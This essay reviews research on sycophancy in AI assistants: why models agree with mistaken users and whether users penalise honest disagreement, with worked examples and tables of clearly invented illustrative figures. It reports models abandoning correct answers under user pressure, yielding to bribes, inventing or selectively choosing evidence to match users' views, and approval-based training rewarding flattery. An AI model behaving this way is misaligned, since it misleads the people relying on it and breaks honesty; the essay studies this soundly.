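Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. The average was 34.2 percent when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it. The wide range across models suggests that developers have considerable control over how sycophantic their assistants are. The scores that Botas and colleagues measured in August 2026 also varied widely.

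Companies publish system cards to report their own findings about a model's abilities and safety. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also reports that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned overall than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. The two Sonnet versions may have been trained differently in many ways, so the improvement doesn't show whether Anthropic changed how it uses people's ratings.

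## Whether assistants agree more when they know less

An adviser might agree with a user who is wrong for several reasons. He may be bluffing, repeating her view because he has nothing better to offer. He may be flattering her, repeating it although he knows better. Or he may want to avoid being checked, and so shift his answer toward her view because she checks only answers that surprise her. These explanations differ in how agreement should change with the adviser's knowledge, so it helps to compare questions a model can answer with questions it can't.

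### What each explanation predicts

If an assistant agrees with users in order to appear informed, it should do so mostly when it lacks the answer. In Hörner and Onuchic's equilibria, the informed adviser tells the truth even when the uninformed one panders. On this account, a model that has learned the answer, or has the right document, shouldn't abandon that answer because a user disagrees.

If agreement is flattery, it should appear even on questions the model can answer correctly, because people can enjoy being told they are right on any subject.

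Cheng and Reshidi show that, for a given advertised precision, pandering disappears as the model's actual precision on a topic falls to zero and as it approaches the advertised level. If agreement is a way of avoiding checks, it should therefore be most common on topics where the model is somewhat precise, but less so than its maker claims.

### How to run the test

A researcher first asks each question without any user opinion and records the model's answer and confidence. She then adds an opinion, such as "I think it's a pipe", measures how far the answer moves, and compares the movement across levels of knowledge. She should also record whether the original answer was right, because confidence alone is a poor measure of knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that finished models typically gave their own answers a probability of 89 to 100 percent, well above their accuracy.

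The main difficulty is that an uncertain model should move somewhat toward the user's view, so only movement beyond that amount is pandering. Suppose the cause of the damp is groundwater, the homeowner says it is a pipe, and people in her position are right 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model should divide its odds on groundwater by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). A model that started at 55 percent should drop to 45 percent and change its answer, while one that started at 90 percent should drop to 86 percent and keep its answer.

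The table shows the probability of groundwater after the homeowner gives her opinion. The figures for the extra movement are invented. The flattering model divides its odds by a further 8, however much information it has. The bluffing model does so only when it has almost no information, and divides them by a further 3 when its starting probability is 75 percent. The model that avoids checks divides them by a further 8 only when it has a moderate amount of information.

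| Before the opinion | Fair allowance for the opinion | Bluffing | Flattery | Avoiding checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 9% | 9% | 45% |
| 75% | 67% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% | 43% | 43% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

The homeowner's opinion changes the flattering model's odds by the same factor in every row, but the model switches to "a pipe" in every row except the last. The test should therefore measure the shift in log odds as well as count changed answers.

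The column for avoiding checks simplifies Cheng and Reshidi's prediction, which is about a model's precision on a whole topic, not its confidence on a single question. Their company would also exaggerate slightly when the model is nearly as precise as advertised. It would exaggerate when the model knows almost nothing too, by an amount that is large compared with how far the model's honest estimates are from the homeowner's view.

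A good test must also control for the mere mention of an answer. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions B without endorsing it. This sentence had between half and all of the effect of telling the model that a professor had chosen B. Attributing the opinion to a third party, as Atwell and colleagues did, helps separate deference to the user from a reaction to the opinion itself.

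### Giving up known answers

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models accepted wrong claims they could otherwise reject, which is early evidence that ignorance alone does not explain why models agree with users. As De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) recount in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, Google's Flan-PaLM models were almost always right when nobody expressed a view, but models of every size changed their answers when the prompt combined a claim of authority with the user's belief.

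De Marez and colleagues tested 56 openly available models. For each model, they kept only questions that it had answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts without seeing any options. The median was 19 correct attempts. They then asked the model to choose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. When the user leaned toward the wrong answer, models switched to it 17 percent of the time if the user was very unsure and 47 percent of the time if the user was very sure. Telling the model that the user was, for example, a professor, but not which answer the user favored, changed fewer than 1 percent of choices.

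Offering money for the wrong answer changed 33 percent of choices, about as many as a fairly confident user did, even though a bribe is no evidence that an answer is right. Some of that effect may have come from repeating the wrong answer.

Botas and colleagues also found that all 18 models they tested deferred more to the user's apparent belief when the user assigned a task than when the user asked about the claim in conversation. Among current flagship models, deference scores rose by 11 to 49 points. Ignorance can't explain this difference, because a model has the same knowledge in both cases. When given a task, it must sometimes have gone along with assumptions it would have questioned in conversation.

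Some recent models also still give up many correct answers. In the comparison by Shapira and colleagues where half of the users' suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of all suggestions, so it adopted at least 56 percent of the wrong ones.

### Differences between subjects

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions on 13 subjects. They asked each question once on its own and once with a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, confidently endorsing a wrong answer. GPT-4 gave the expert's answer to 94 percent of the questions on international law and 43 percent of those on elementary mathematics. Cheng and Reshidi say their theory could help explain this contrast.

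Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform more on subjects where they are less certain. But GPT-4 had answered 85 percent of the international law questions correctly on its own, so it abandoned most of its correct answers. It also followed the expert on 86 percent of questions about abstract algebra, compared with 66 percent for anatomy, so it did not always conform less in mathematics. The wording of the expert's claim also varied by subject, which may account for some of the differences.

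In one example, GPT-4 correctly explained that a ring, a kind of algebraic system, need not contain an element that acts like the number 1. When a supposed mathematics professor endorsed the opposite answer, GPT-4 deferred to the professor and attributed the wrong definition to advanced textbooks. It couldn't have given its original explanation if it had lacked the answer.

These contrasts also shrank in later models. GPT-5 followed the expert on 5 percent of the international law questions and none of the elementary mathematics questions.

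Ranaldi and Pucci's *When Large Language Models Contradict Humans?* (2023) compared questions of opinion with questions that have an objective answer and, according to Cheng and Reshidi, found more sycophancy on opinions. This is consistent with flattery, but a model may also have good reason to accommodate a user's values. Agreeing to avoid checks is a less natural explanation, because nobody can look up the correct answer to a question of taste.

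### When the first answer is wrong or uncertain

Celebi and colleagues' results also let us compare questions that a model originally answered correctly with those it got wrong. The table shows how often some of the models switched to the expert's wrong answer, excluding questions where the model had already chosen that answer.

| Model | Switched when originally right | Switched when originally wrong |
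|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 8% |

All 22 models switched more often when they had been wrong, though the difference was tiny for the smallest model. GPT-4 mostly followed the expert whether or not it knew the answer, while GPT-5 almost never gave up a correct answer. But GPT-5's 8 percent represents only five of 66 questions, and a model may be confident in a wrong answer.

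Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, told three models to answer 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries with "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The researchers then added the user's belief. When the models reasoned before answering, an incorrect belief changed 56.1 percent of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8 percent of Doubao's to the user's wrong answer. The highest rate reported for answers that had been correct is 12.1 percent, for DeepSeek without reasoning.

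A model that switches from "Uncertain" to the user's belief is the closest match to a quack who confidently agrees. The user's belief may give an uncertain model some reason to lean that way, but rarely enough to justify a definite answer. Reasoning made this switch more common in all three models, though it made them less likely to abandon a correct answer for "Uncertain". Telling models to judge independently of the user's belief raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points but didn't improve the other two models' accuracy.

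### Confidence and the size of the shift

Yao and colleagues come closest to running the full test. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by how strongly it preferred its own answer to the wrong one the user would suggest. They then added the wrong suggestion to each question, as in "I think the answer is B". The resulting shift in log odds varied by at most a factor of two or three across the groups, while the model's original preference for its own answer grew several-fold from the least confident group to the most confident. Models therefore changed many of their least confident answers but only a few percent of their most confident ones.

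This resembles the flattery column in the table above. The model changes its answers most often when it is unsure, but mainly because a similar push is more likely to overturn a weak preference. A model that gave every user's claim too much weight as evidence would show the same pattern, even if it had no tendency to flatter.

In conversation, confidence did almost nothing to stop several models from switching answers once the user named a different one. Qwen 2.5 was an exception, switching almost every time when it was least confident but only about a quarter of the time when it was most confident. These small models answered with a single letter, so assistants that reason before answering may behave differently.

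De Marez and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions usually made large models harder to sway but sometimes made small ones easier to sway. When resistance improved, it was mainly because training had strengthened the models' original preference for the truth.

### Documents and search tools

If assistants agree because they are bluffing, giving them the right document should stop them, since the document would turn Hörner and Onuchic's ungrounded system into a grounded one.

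Shapira and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They gave four frontier models a wrong answer that appeared to come from a lookup tool, and found it particularly influential. When a user and an external source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever seemed more trustworthy. A search result that contradicts the user may therefore reduce agreement with her, but one that supports her mistake could increase it. Most models were swayed nearly as much when the user merely reported the tool's supposed answer.

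Reducing agreement may also make an assistant pay less attention to its documents. In two small open models, researchers found 1,000 internal weights that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they were also less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities changed little.

The lookup experiment planted wrong answers and didn't compare how much a model agrees with the user when it has a real search tool and when it doesn't. A direct test would ask the same question with and without the relevant document, and in each case with and without the user's mistaken opinion. If the bluff theory is right, the opinion should have a large effect when the document is missing and almost none when it is present.

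### Which prediction fits best

A broad tendency to give users' claims too much weight fits the evidence better than bluffing alone. Models change their answers more often when they know less, but many also give up answers they know. Flattery would explain both facts, but Shapira and colleagues found that a user's claim had about the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer, which counts against flattery aimed at immediate approval. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that bluffing may also contribute when a model is uncertain.

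These studies show no sign that agreement decreases when models have very little information, but they don't test Cheng and Reshidi's prediction fairly. Their theory concerns numerical estimates, which an assistant can move toward the user's by any amount, while most of these experiments offered a fixed set of answers. An assistant with no information also isn't pandering, in their sense, when it repeats the user's estimate. In a better test, researchers would ask for figures, such as repair costs, on topics where the model has different amounts of information. They would compare each answer with a fair combination of the user's estimate and the model's own, and measure how often users check surprising figures.

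These experiments also don't test Hörner and Onuchic's prediction that an uninformed system with a strong reputation makes more conservative errors than one with a weak reputation. Their proposed test is to vary the system's disclosed identity and reputation, then check whether its errors move toward answers that users already find plausible. Changing the name shown to users may not be enough, because a trained model won't necessarily adjust to a new reputation as a strategic adviser would. Researchers might have to train two copies of the same model, one on ratings from people who believed its answers came from a trusted company and the other on ratings from people who believed they came from an unknown company. They could then compare the copies' errors on questions that neither could answer.

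## Whether users penalise an assistant that challenges them

Training on approval discourages honest disagreement only if people approve of it less than agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. However, people who say they want truthful AI may still dislike it when an assistant honestly disagrees with them.

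Suppose the homeowner with the damp cellar tells an assistant that a pipe is leaking, and it answers that groundwater is more likely. She can penalise the assistant by rating the answer badly, trusting it less, taking her next question elsewhere, or ignoring the advice and digging up the floor. She may do some of these and not others. If she gives the answer a thumbs-down but still has the wall tested, training on her rating would make such answers less common even though she acted on the advice.

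A user may also object to an answer's tone rather than its substance. If she blames a pipe for damp, an assistant could reply "You're wrong about the pipe" or "A pipe was a sensible guess, but damp that gets worse after rain suggests groundwater." Both replies contradict her equally, but the second is more tactful. If users dislike only the first, developers can solve the problem by making assistants more tactful, but if they dislike both, they are penalising the disagreement itself.

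### Personal conflicts

In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) found that users penalised an assistant that challenged them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

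After these live conversations, participants rated the approving chatbot's responses 9 percent higher for quality than the critical chatbot's. They also trusted its competence 8 percent more and its integrity 9 percent more. They rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

People gave the critical adviser lower ratings, but its replies still influenced them. Participants who received critical replies were less convinced that they had been in the right and more willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the imagined disputes, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from criticism and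 how much from approval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In the live conversations, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second chatbot therefore condemned people whatever they had done, while an honest adviser would sometimes have sided with them. Some participants may have marked the chatbot down for poor judgement. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the critical reply matched the forum's verdict. Participants there still rated the approving reply higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

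A harsh tone doesn't seem to explain the penalty. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers told the critical AI to remain polite. In one experiment they also wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and informal and the other neutral and machine-like. The style modestly affected how moral people thought the AI was, but did not significantly affect their ratings of its quality, their trust in its competence or their willingness to return.

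People who say they would return to an assistant may not do so, and those who say they wouldn't may return anyway. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, users were almost as willing to take a personal problem to a sycophantic assistant as to a close friend or relative. When people could choose between response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. An assistant can therefore lose users to a more agreeable rival even if they respect its advice.

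### Political opinions

People also preferred agreement when they discussed politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

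People in the experiments consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them over the disagreeable ones. They thought the disagreeable chatbots were highly biased and the validating ones unbiased, although the researchers had told both which side to take. A user who mistakes disagreement for bias will trust an honest assistant less when it disagrees.

The disagreeable chatbots still had some influence. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that they made people's attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the comparison group, while validating chatbots made them 2.68 points more extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

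In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues gave facts to some chatbots of each kind and had the others validate or disagree without facts. The effect on attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, while the effect on enjoyment came from validation. An assistant might therefore keep much of its appeal if it acknowledged a user's concerns while presenting unwelcome facts. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include such a chatbot.

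### An assistant that puts accuracy first

A company deciding whether to make its assistant more honest needs to know how users would compare the new version with the current one. Naveed and Fain made that comparison in November 2026, using GPT-5.4-mini in its default state and with three different sets of instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, remain respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Of the two sycophantic versions, one could still raise gentle concerns and the other put agreement before accuracy.

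The researchers first tested whether the assistants gave up correct answers when a simulated user kept challenging them. Then 200 people each talked with one of the assistants about three policy questions: a four-day working week, stronger moderation of social media and a ban on single-use plastics. The table shows how far each assistant scored above the objective one on five-point scales, after adjustment for other differences between participants and topics.

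| Assistant | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the default assistant about half a point more than the objective one, which agreed with them less. The two sycophantic versions, which agreed with them more than the default did, didn't differ significantly from it on respect, satisfaction or trust.

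Users exchanged about as many messages with the objective assistant as with the others, and they changed their opinions about as often. However, their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6 percent of those with the default one. Losing confidence might be a sensible response to good counterarguments, but it may also be unpleasant.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with an assistant's feedback. Those with the objective assistant lengthened their drafts by about 15 words on average, compared with nine for those with the default. The objective assistant's franker feedback seems to have led people to revise more, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between the two groups.

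These results have two limitations. The participants who rated the assistants were discussing opinions, so they never saw the objective version's advantage on factual questions. Naveed and Fain also changed tone and substance together. They asked the objective version to be respectful, but it may still have sounded cold, and users rated it lowest for respect.

### Everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people slightly disliked extra agreement when they had a decision to make. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and an investment fund, or deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning on each task. They then made some choices alone and others after talking for about three minutes to either an ordinary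 assistant or one that encouraged them to feel confident in their leaning.

On average, 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic one. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out some people's choices. They chose the more sycophantic assistant again 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, but this difference is small enough that it might be due to chance.

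The quality of the model mattered more. Participants who talked to GPT-5.2 rated their chatbot 0.18 points more useful than those who talked to the older GPT-4o did, and they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again. They were also keener to consult an assistant on tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to consult one on moral choices.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one. Their results suggest that companies wouldn't gain users by making their assistants more agreeable. The study didn't test an assistant that challenged people more, which is the change an honest company would make, so it doesn't show that companies could make their assistants less agreeable without losing users.

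Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that competition was making assistants more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment, two for each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the supporting and opposing considerations in the replies. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. However, a model that is even-handed about savings might still side with its user in a family quarrel. The eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested on Reddit posts took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases, although the forum had judged all of those posters to be in the wrong.

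### Agreement and flattery

Users may like agreement but become suspicious when it comes with compliments. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept to a balanced view, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when its tone was neutral, but did the opposite when it was complimentary.

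Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought but suspect manipulation when several appear together. If so, an assistant would pander most successfully by agreeing quietly. It would gain trust by sounding thoughtful and coming round to the user's view, but lose trust if it called that view brilliant. The experiment shows that quiet agreement has an advantage over balance. It doesn't show how people respond to open disagreement, because the balanced chatbot didn't argue against users.

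Agreeing with users can also reduce their trust when it involves factual errors. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) studied 100 people who used a language model for a task. Those whose model gave false answers to suit their beliefs relied on it only 58 percent of the time and said they trusted it less afterwards, while the comparison group's trust rose. Users can therefore penalise an agreeable assistant when they notice its mistakes, but mistakes are harder to notice in a personal dispute or a political argument, where there may be no answer to check.

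### Why the findings differ

The penalty seems to depend on the topic. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel with a friend has more self-respect at stake than someone who asks about a tax bill and mostly wants the right figure. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identities. But Naveed and Fain also found a penalty when the topic was a four-day working week, which is less personal than a family quarrel.

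The experiments also varied the assistant's behaviour by very different amounts. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always condemned. Conlon and Schwardmann raised the share of supporting considerations by about 15 percentage points, and even their more sycophantic assistant mentioned some opposing ones. Ratings could change little after a small shift in agreement and still change a lot after a reversal.

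Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already be close to the level of agreement that users like best. Naveed and Fain's results fit this well, since satisfaction fell when the assistant agreed less than the default and didn't rise when it agreed more. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also fits. It did well with the users who tried it before release, but OpenAI withdrew it for being too eager to please. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do. The critical chatbot therefore agreed far less than users are used to, and this explanation predicts that they would penalise it.

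If this is right, competition would neither keep increasing sycophancy nor reduce it. A company that made its assistant more candid than its rivals' would lose some approval, at least at first. But users probably differ in how much sycophancy they prefer. The wide differences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between models also suggest that companies can sell assistants that agree with users to very different degrees.

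### Whether users see through agreement

An assistant's agreement does less harm if users discount it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people leaning in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart when they decided alone. After they talked to the ordinary assistant, their choices were 0.22 standard deviations closer, although the assistant had mostly supported their leanings. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict this result, 82 percent expected the choices to move further apart. With the more sycophantic assistant, choices were about as far apart as with no assistant.

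Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some slant and correct for it. Suppose two homeowners need identical repairs, but one expects to pay £1,500 and the other £2,500. The assistant's information points to £2,000, but it moves each answer £300 toward what the user expects, so it tells them £1,700 and £2,300. If both know about the slant, they can work out that the real estimate is £2,000. If each then averages that estimate with her own, they end up at £1,750 and £2,250, and the gap between them falls from £1,000 to £500. If they take the assistant's answers at face value and average those with their own estimates, they end up at £1,600 and £2,400, a gap of £800.

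Suppose a new version of the assistant repeats each homeowner's own figure. If the homeowners still assume a slant of £300, their final estimates will be £1,650 and £2,350, which are £700 apart. Extra sycophancy therefore does harm when users don't expect it. This may explain why the more sycophantic assistant didn't bring people closer together, and why those who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did. But the experiment didn't measure what slant participants expected, and the assistant also gave them useful facts and improved their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

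Other evidence suggests that many people don't notice the slant. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the approving AI as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) as evidence that AI may strengthen people's tendency to favour what they already believe. In that experiment, 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule.

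Even a user who knows about sycophancy and reasons perfectly can end up convinced of something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations about a claim that is either true or false. The user starts out 50 percent confident that the claim is true. In each round she says whether she thinks it is true, answering "true" with a probability equal to her current confidence. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make it up.

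Chandra and colleagues also studied a sycophantic chatbot that can't lie but can choose which truth to report. Suppose the cause of the damp is groundwater and the homeowner says it is a pipe. An impartial chatbot would give her evidence for a pipe 40 percent of the time. The selective chatbot does so unless both pieces point to groundwater, which is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64,

or 64 percent of the time. A homeowner who took it for impartial would raise her belief in a pipe from 50 to 60 percent after hearing such evidence. If she knew that the chatbot always selected evidence this way, she would raise it to only 57 percent. She would also learn more from a reply that contradicted her, because it would mean that both pieces of evidence pointed to groundwater.

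The informed user in the simulations doesn't know how often her chatbot is sycophantic. She has to infer this from the same answers she uses to judge the claim, so repeated agreement could mean that she is right or that the chatbot is flattering her. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99 percent sure of the false answer. A user who knew nothing about sycophancy became that sure in half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence.

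Informed users did this much less often, but when 10 to 50 percent of responses were sycophantic, they still did it more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, they tended to notice the sycophancy. When the chatbot could only select true evidence, the risk was higher than with an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20 percent of responses were sycophantic, because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

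Such failures must be rare, though, for users who understand how the chatbot might behave. Bayes' rule implies that such a user, starting at 50 percent, can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely.

Chandra and colleagues' result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the average effect of a single short conversation, while Chandra and colleagues counted extreme outcomes after many rounds on one question. The average could improve even if a few people became badly misled. The simulated user also has no other source of information, and each opinion she states affects what she hears next. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, such a spiral had little time to develop, and the assistant regularly raised points against the participants' views.

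### What an honest answer costs

In Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium, an informed adviser can't gain by lying to a chooser who only wants to find the better-informed adviser. The experiments on assistants instead recorded how people felt about an answer, usually without giving them any way to find out which assistant was better informed. They don't refute the theorem, but they do count against using it to predict that real users will rate honest and agreeable answers equally. On personal conflicts and matters of opinion, an assistant that challenges users more than current products do will probably get lower ratings. On practical decisions, agreeing more than current products do seems to bring no benefit, and nobody has shown how agreeing less would affect ratings.

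Naveed and Fain propose varying accuracy, agreement and tone within the same conversation, which would show whether users forgive a challenge that turns out to be correct. The timing of the rating would also matter. Suppose the homeowner takes 0.6 points off an answer that contradicts her, close to the drop in satisfaction that Naveed and Fain measured, and three points off an agreeable answer if she learns that it was wrong. When she is mistaken, the honest answer earns the higher average rating only if she has more than a one in five chance (0.6 / 3) of discovering the mistake before she rates the answer. Someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down a few seconds after reading will seldom have discovered it by then.
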